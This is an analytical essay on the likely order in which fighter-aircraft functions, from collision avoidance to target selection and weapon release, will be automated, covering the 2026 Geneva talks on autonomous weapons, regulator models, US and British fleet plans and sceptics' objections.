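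The argument for letting machines decide to attack is strongest when a delay would kill people and the target is hard to mistake for anything civilian, such as a ballistic missile falling on a city. It is weaker when there is time to check the target again.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Their experts have two years to "elaborate" a possible accord, but the decision leaves open whether it will be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

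The majority could not impose its view because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Campaigners saw it as another delay after more than a decade of talks.

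The same consensus rule will apply in 2028, which favours a text loose enough for the states that build these weapons to accept, perhaps one close to the American and British standards of appropriate human judgement or involvement. Countries that want stronger rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s, but the United States and Russia would probably not join.

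## In what order are more functions likely to be automated?

Air forces will probably automate functions one at a time, beginning with those where a pilot has too little time to act and a mistake does little harm. From about 2030, uncrewed jets will probably fly and manoeuvre by themselves in regular service, on tasks set by a person. Choosing which aircraft to attack will probably be automated last, because software can mistake an airliner for an enemy and nobody can reverse a missile hit.

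### Where each function stands

| Function | Test flights | In service | Allowed to act alone | What developers have to show next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Ground and other aircraft | Ground only, on F-16s and F-35s | Yes | A fast, secure data link between fighters |
| Defensive manoeuvre | X-62A, against simulated missiles | No | Only in tests | Few needless turns with real warning sensors |
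| Threat ranking | Learned identification on an F-35 | Simpler forms | Yes, to inform the pilot | Error rates in mixed traffic and under jamming |
| Tactical advice | Spoken threat reports in an exercise | No known use in fighters | No, the pilot decides | Valid advice from real sensors, short enough to use |
| Combat manoeuvring | X-62A, Gripen E, uncrewed wingmen | No | Only in tests | Success against several deceptive opponents |
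| Target selection | No published test with unknown aircraft | Some ground-based air defences | In the US, usually only after senior review | Reliable identification among civilian and friendly aircraft |
| Weapon release | On a person's command | On a person's command | No, by US Air Force policy | That software holds fire when the situation changes |

A function can be far ahead on one measure and behind on another. Simple threat ranking entered service early because it only informs the pilot. Combat manoeuvring has had much more impressive test flights but is not yet in service. The technology for weapon release largely exists, and an uncrewed wingman can already carry out the firing sequence once a person approves. However, it is not permitted to fire without approval, and the evidence needed to justify that permission is lacking.

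### Four tests

Four factors help to predict which functions will be automated next: how little time a person has to respond, how clearly developers can define success, how much harm a wrong action does, and whether anyone can reverse the action.

| Function | Time for a person | Clear definition of success | Harm from a wrong action | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | About a second | Yes | Usually low | Yes |
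| Missile evasion | Seconds | Mostly | Medium to high | Partly |
| Threat ranking | Seconds to minutes | Partly | Low until the pilot acts on it | Yes |
| Tactical advice | Seconds to minutes | Rarely | Low until the pilot acts on it | Yes |
| Combat manoeuvring | Seconds | Within a set task | High near other aircraft | Partly |
| Target selection | Seconds to minutes | Rarely | Very high | Until the weapon leaves |
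| Weapon release | Seconds | For timing only | Very high | No |

The tests conflict over missile evasion, where time is short but a needless turn can do harm. As a rough rule, acting without waiting for a person is better on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Here *p* is the chance that the warning is real, *L* is the loss from waiting if it is real, and *C* is the loss from acting if it is false.

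If waiting for the pilot raises the chance of losing a $100 million fighter by 30 percentage points, *L* is $30 million, leaving aside the value of the pilot's life. With 100 false warnings for each real one, as in the earlier example, automatic evasion is worthwhile only if a needless evasion costs less than $300,000 on average. A wasted flare costs far less than that, but a hard turn may cost more if it occasionally injures a pilot or causes a collision. Over a battlefield where half the warnings are real, the limit rises to $30 million.

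The first limit falls to $90,000 for an uncrewed wingman that costs $30 million, but no one is aboard to be hurt by a needless turn. Automatic evasion will therefore probably enter service on uncrewed jets first. On crewed fighters, it may begin as a mode that pilots switch on in dangerous airspace.

The tests also conflict over weapons. Reversibility favours automating target selection before weapon release, because a person can correct a badly chosen target until the missile leaves. Clarity favours the opposite order, because software can calculate when to fire from range, speed and angle but has no formula for whether an aircraft is hostile. The Pentagon's directive already counts a weapon as semi-autonomous when a person selects the target and software times the shot. Software will probably time shots for years before anyone lets it choose targets.

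### The likely order

Together, the tests suggest roughly this order for new functions:

1. Avoiding other aircraft as well as the ground. AFRL cites a Pentagon projection that the combined system, Auto ICAS, would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040 on the F-16 and F-35 alone. It could enter service within a few years if the Air Force pays for the missing data link.
2. Ranking and filtering threats with learned software, in the late 2020s. Pilots can ignore a bad ranking if they have time to notice it, and uncrewed wingmen will soon send them far more data to sort.
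3. Flying and manoeuvring uncrewed wingmen, from about 2030. A person will still set the task and the limits.
4. Timing shots at targets that a person has chosen, on armed wingmen at about the same time or soon afterwards.
5. Evading missiles, in the early 2030s on uncrewed jets and later on crewed fighters. Tactical advice for fighter pilots may arrive in the same period, because it is hard to score in training and a busy pilot has little time to check it.
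6. Choosing targets within limits of area and time. Incoming missiles and drones will probably come first, because they leave little time and carry no people. Crewed aircraft will come last, and perhaps only in a major war.

The first and last places in this order are more certain than those in between. A large war could cause missile evasion to be automated earlier, because more warnings would be real and commanders would accept more risk.

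### Two models of the stages

The European aviation regulator EASA forecast in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that AI in airliners and air traffic control would begin by assisting people, with first approvals in 2025. Teaming, in which AI makes some decisions under human oversight, would follow by about 2035. Advanced automation would arrive gradually between 2035 and 2050, first with human supervision and then without it. Full autonomy would probably come after 2050. EASA based these dates on forecasts from industry and called the 2035 date a prediction, not a formal target.

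The last date seems very late, given that uncrewed jets are already flying, because EASA uses a stricter definition of autonomy. EASA defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal, or the conditions it works in, without outside control. A wingman that plans its own route around a patrol area does not qualify if a person ordered the patrol.

The functions of a combat aircraft move through EASA's stages separately, so the sequence is more useful as a guide to what regulators will approve first. EASA suggests in its 2026 conference paper that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This favours tools that advise over tools that act in an office, where an engineer can check the answer. The advantage is smaller in a cockpit, because a pilot with six seconds can verify very little.

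A model from the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air power, suits uncrewed combat jets better because it grades functions separately. Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022), in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, divide a pilot's work into three categories, each with five levels of autonomy:

- Core functions fly and navigate the aircraft.
- Mission functions manage sensors, tactics and weapons.
- Teaming functions coordinate it with other aircraft.

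Penney and colleagues think core functions benefit most from mature technology, such as the digital flight controls and automatic throttles already in use. The uncrewed wingmen fit this pattern, since take-off and landing are the most automated parts of their flights. But the core category also includes avoiding threats and manoeuvring against a moving target, which are much harder. The categories also depend on each other. If a sensor has a poor view of a target, a mission function may have to command a core function to move the aircraft. An agent that flies very well may therefore fly to the wrong place if its mission software is weak.

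### Fleet plans for the 2030s

The US Air Force wants at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft in service by 2032. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink expects them to fly "many of the same missions" as today's crewed fighters, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). In 2023 the service was preparing for more than 1,000, according to *New in 2024* (Losey, 2023). The new figure is not necessarily a cut, because it is a minimum for 2032.

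The crewed fleet would grow at the same time. In an October 2026 report to Congress, the Air Force said it would need 1,509 combat-ready fighters by 2035, up from 1,369 in the previous year's report. That number corresponds to "medium risk", and reducing the risk to low would take 1,723 fighters (Gray, 2026, *USAF Needs ‘1,509 Combat-Ready Jets’ by 2035*). The service therefore does not plan to replace its pilots with drones in this period.

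Most of those fighters would also fly without uncrewed wingmen. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that officials and companies have suggested three to eight drones per fighter. At three per fighter, 500 drones would accompany about 167 fighters, or 11 percent of the planned fleet, and at eight, about 62 fighters.

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter called GCAP, which should enter service from 2035 and be able to fly with or without a pilot. Britain also plans to fly uncrewed combat jets in its own airspace in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *RAF’s Next Fighter Could Be Its Last Crewed Combat Jet*). BAE Systems wants to start test-flying a wingman called Brontanax the same year and have it in service around 2030 (Aviation Today, *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)*). Britain's defence review keeps crewed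 fighters at the centre of air defence until AI is capable and reliable enough, but sets no date for that.

### How earlier forecasts and programmes turned out

Auto GCAS took about 30 years to get from the first research in the 1980s to regular service on F-16s. NASA and the Air Force finished the joint flight tests in August 2010, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 refit began four years later, in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in collisions with the ground in November and December 2014, early in the refit. The system saved two other pilots within its first four months.

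The two American wingmen first flew in 2025, and the Air Force expects them to enter service around the end of the decade. They would have to complete nearly all their testing in about the time Auto GCAS took to get from its last research flights to the fleet. That is possible because they are new aircraft with suitable computers and no pilot to protect. Auto GCAS also lost time when the Air Force halted the programme for reasons that had little to do with technology.

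The thirty years that Auto GCAS took are a poor estimate of how long the next function will take, and they may be too encouraging, because Auto GCAS succeeded. The Pilot's Associate began two years later and never reached service as its planners intended. Auto ICAS did well in flight tests in 2017 but was then delayed because it needed a data link.

Forecasts of the last crewed fighter have a poor record. In 1957 a British defence white paper stated that the Royal Air Force was unlikely to need a fighter more advanced than the one that became the Lightning, because missiles would take over. Britain later bought Phantoms, Tornados, Typhoons and F-35s, all crewed. In 2015 US Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy bought, but the Navy has since sought another.

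The head of the Royal Air Force, Sir Harv Smyth, wrote in November 2026 that GCAP is "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build". Ryan reports that Smyth expects people to direct autonomous aircraft, set their limits and remain accountable for them. This forecast has better evidence than the earlier ones did, because software has now flown real fighters in mock combat. It is also modest, because if GCAP enters service in 2035 and lasts 30 years, pilots could still be flying it in 2065.

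### Pressures and brakes

Jamming creates the clearest need for autonomy. An uncrewed jet that loses its radio link has to navigate, avoid other aircraft and get home without help, so its designers must automate those functions. It does not have to choose new targets, because it can hold fire. The need to react quickly is also a stronger reason to automate defence than attack, since a person can often delay an attack but not an incoming missile.

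Shortages of pilots and aircraft add to the pressure to automate. *Congress may alter Air Force fighter structure* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force has fewer fighters than its required minimum of 1,145 and that Congress is considering changes to the fleet. Drones could expand the fleet without requiring a pilot for each aircraft. But as long as fighter pilots direct them, the drones depend on people who are in short supply, so the Air Force has a reason to reduce how much attention each drone needs.

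If each wingman takes 30 seconds of every five minutes, as in the earlier example, eight would take 80 percent of a pilot's time. To direct eight in the time that three take, the pilot could spend only about 11 seconds on each, so the software would have to make more of the decisions.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that connecting all the sensors could mean "drowning people in the data". Trevithick presents this as a problem the Air Force must solve before using the wingmen operationally. The problem slows their fielding, but it is also a reason to automate threat ranking early.

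Rival programmes in China, Turkey and elsewhere put pressure on governments to move quickly. They also give governments a reason to accept weaker evidence that their own software is reliable, although a rival's progress does not make that software more reliable.

Cost also limits how quickly the Air Force can field autonomous wingmen. It has used a price of about $30 million per aircraft, though officials say the programme is coming in below that. At $30 million each, buying 500 over the six budget years from 2027 to 2032 would take about $2.5 billion a year. The service requested $996.5 million for 2027, so spending would have to rise steeply even before counting fuel, maintenance, weapons and operators. Cheaper drones would help, but those with poor sensors are harder to trust with identification.

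The law slows automation most for the functions at the end of the list, and the Geneva talks may add more limits. Pilots also need time to trust a system, since they learn to do so mainly by flying with it.

### Does faster AI mean earlier service?

Rapid progress in AI has already shortened development. During Have Remy, engineers updated the AI agents almost overnight and flew them again the next day, according to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*. The agents pulled just under 6 g and stayed within the jet's limits. Engineers may soon be able to train new tactics in days instead of spending months writing them.

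If AI speeds up only the development of a function, the total time to bring it into service falls by a smaller proportion. Suppose a function needs three years of development, three of flight testing, two for approval and two to install it across the fleet. If AI cuts development to three months, the total falls from ten years to seven and a quarter. Halving the flight testing as well, for example by using software to search simulations for likely failures, would bring the total to five and three quarters. Approval and installation would then take up most of the remaining time.

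Better software can also take longer to test. It takes about 150 trials without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier wrongly flags no more than 2 percent of harmless aircraft. Showing that the rate is no more than 0.02 percent takes about 15,000. An air force could accept the better classifier after only 150 trials, but it would then have no grounds for giving that classifier more authority than the weaker one.

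Civil regulators have not sped up to match. EASA planned to publish draft guidance on advanced automation in 2025 but did not release it until June 2026. The roadmap projected a final policy by 2028.

Progress in AI will therefore probably speed up automation, with testing and approval making up a larger share of the remaining delay. It should help most with manoeuvring and missile evasion, where a simulator can score millions of attempts. Target selection should benefit least, because developers have few real examples of an enemy trying to look harmless and often cannot agree on the right answer.

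### A route that skips the cockpit

Autonomy may come from uncrewed aircraft rather than from cockpit assistance. EASA noticed that the drone industry wanted to reach the last stage sooner than airlines did. An uncrewed jet needs software to fly it from the start, so its designers cannot begin with a display that helps a pilot. They also do not have to work around existing cockpits and pilots' habits. A crash is expensive but does not kill a pilot, so testers can take more risks.

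Recent test aircraft fit this idea. The YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously on its first flight. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, another uncrewed wingman, made its first "fully autonomous" flight in 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). That label means only that nobody steered the aircraft, so it could also describe a jet following a stored route with almost nothing for the software to decide.

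Autonomy Global reports that OJ Sanchez, the head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, thinks jumping straight to highly autonomous wingmen, without step-by-step testing on aircraft such as the X-62A, is "highly unlikely" to succeed. Lockheed Martin has an interest in this view, since it runs such tests and did not win the contracts for the first two wingmen. But Shield AI's history independently supports it. Shield AI owns the company whose agent won the 2020 dogfights, and it now supplies software for the YFQ-44A. Crewed test flights gave Shield AI experience before its software flew aircraft with no pilot aboard.

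Developers of uncrewed jets have tested with pilots, but they have not first put cockpit assistance into service. Functions may even move from uncrewed jets to crewed ones. If an agent had evaded missiles on uncrewed jets for several years, designers could use its record when adapting it for a crewed fighter, though they would still have to keep its maneuvers within what a pilot's body can tolerate.

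Taking the pilot out of the aircraft does much less to bring forward the automation of target selection. It removes the person most at risk from a bad turn, but it does not protect the people in an airliner that the software mistakes for a bomber. Misidentification therefore remains an obstacle on both routes.

### The sceptics' case

Trimble, in *Does Software Now Allow Fighters To Operate Autonomously?*, grants that software may already avoid collisions better than most pilots, but doubts that it can do the rest of a fighter pilot's job. The agents in the 2020 contest had the opponent's exact position, while a real aircraft would need sensors covering every direction and enough computing power to process their data. Long-range combat also requires a pilot to weigh uncertain sensor data against the rules of engagement.

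The flights with live sensors in 2025 and 2026 have weakened the first part of this argument by showing that agents can manoeuvre on imperfect data, at least against one cooperative opponent. The second part is as strong as before, because the organisers had already decided who the enemy was.

Trimble's hardest case is the interception of an aircraft that has entered restricted airspace, a common task for fighters. The aircraft's pilot may be lost, have a broken radio or be planning an attack. The interceptor's pilot may fly alongside, look into the other cockpit, signal and wait. The right decision is nearly always not to shoot, so a program that never fired would score very well in training but fail to stop a real attack. Developers could add more simulated attacks, but software trained on too many of them might fire at a lost private pilot.

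A sceptic could accept every other step in the likely order and still expect people to handle such encounters for decades. A useful test would mix airliners, friendly jets with broken transponders and aircraft pretending to be lost, without identifying them to the software. The results would have to include how often the software requested human help, since software that did so every time would be safe but would save the pilot no work.
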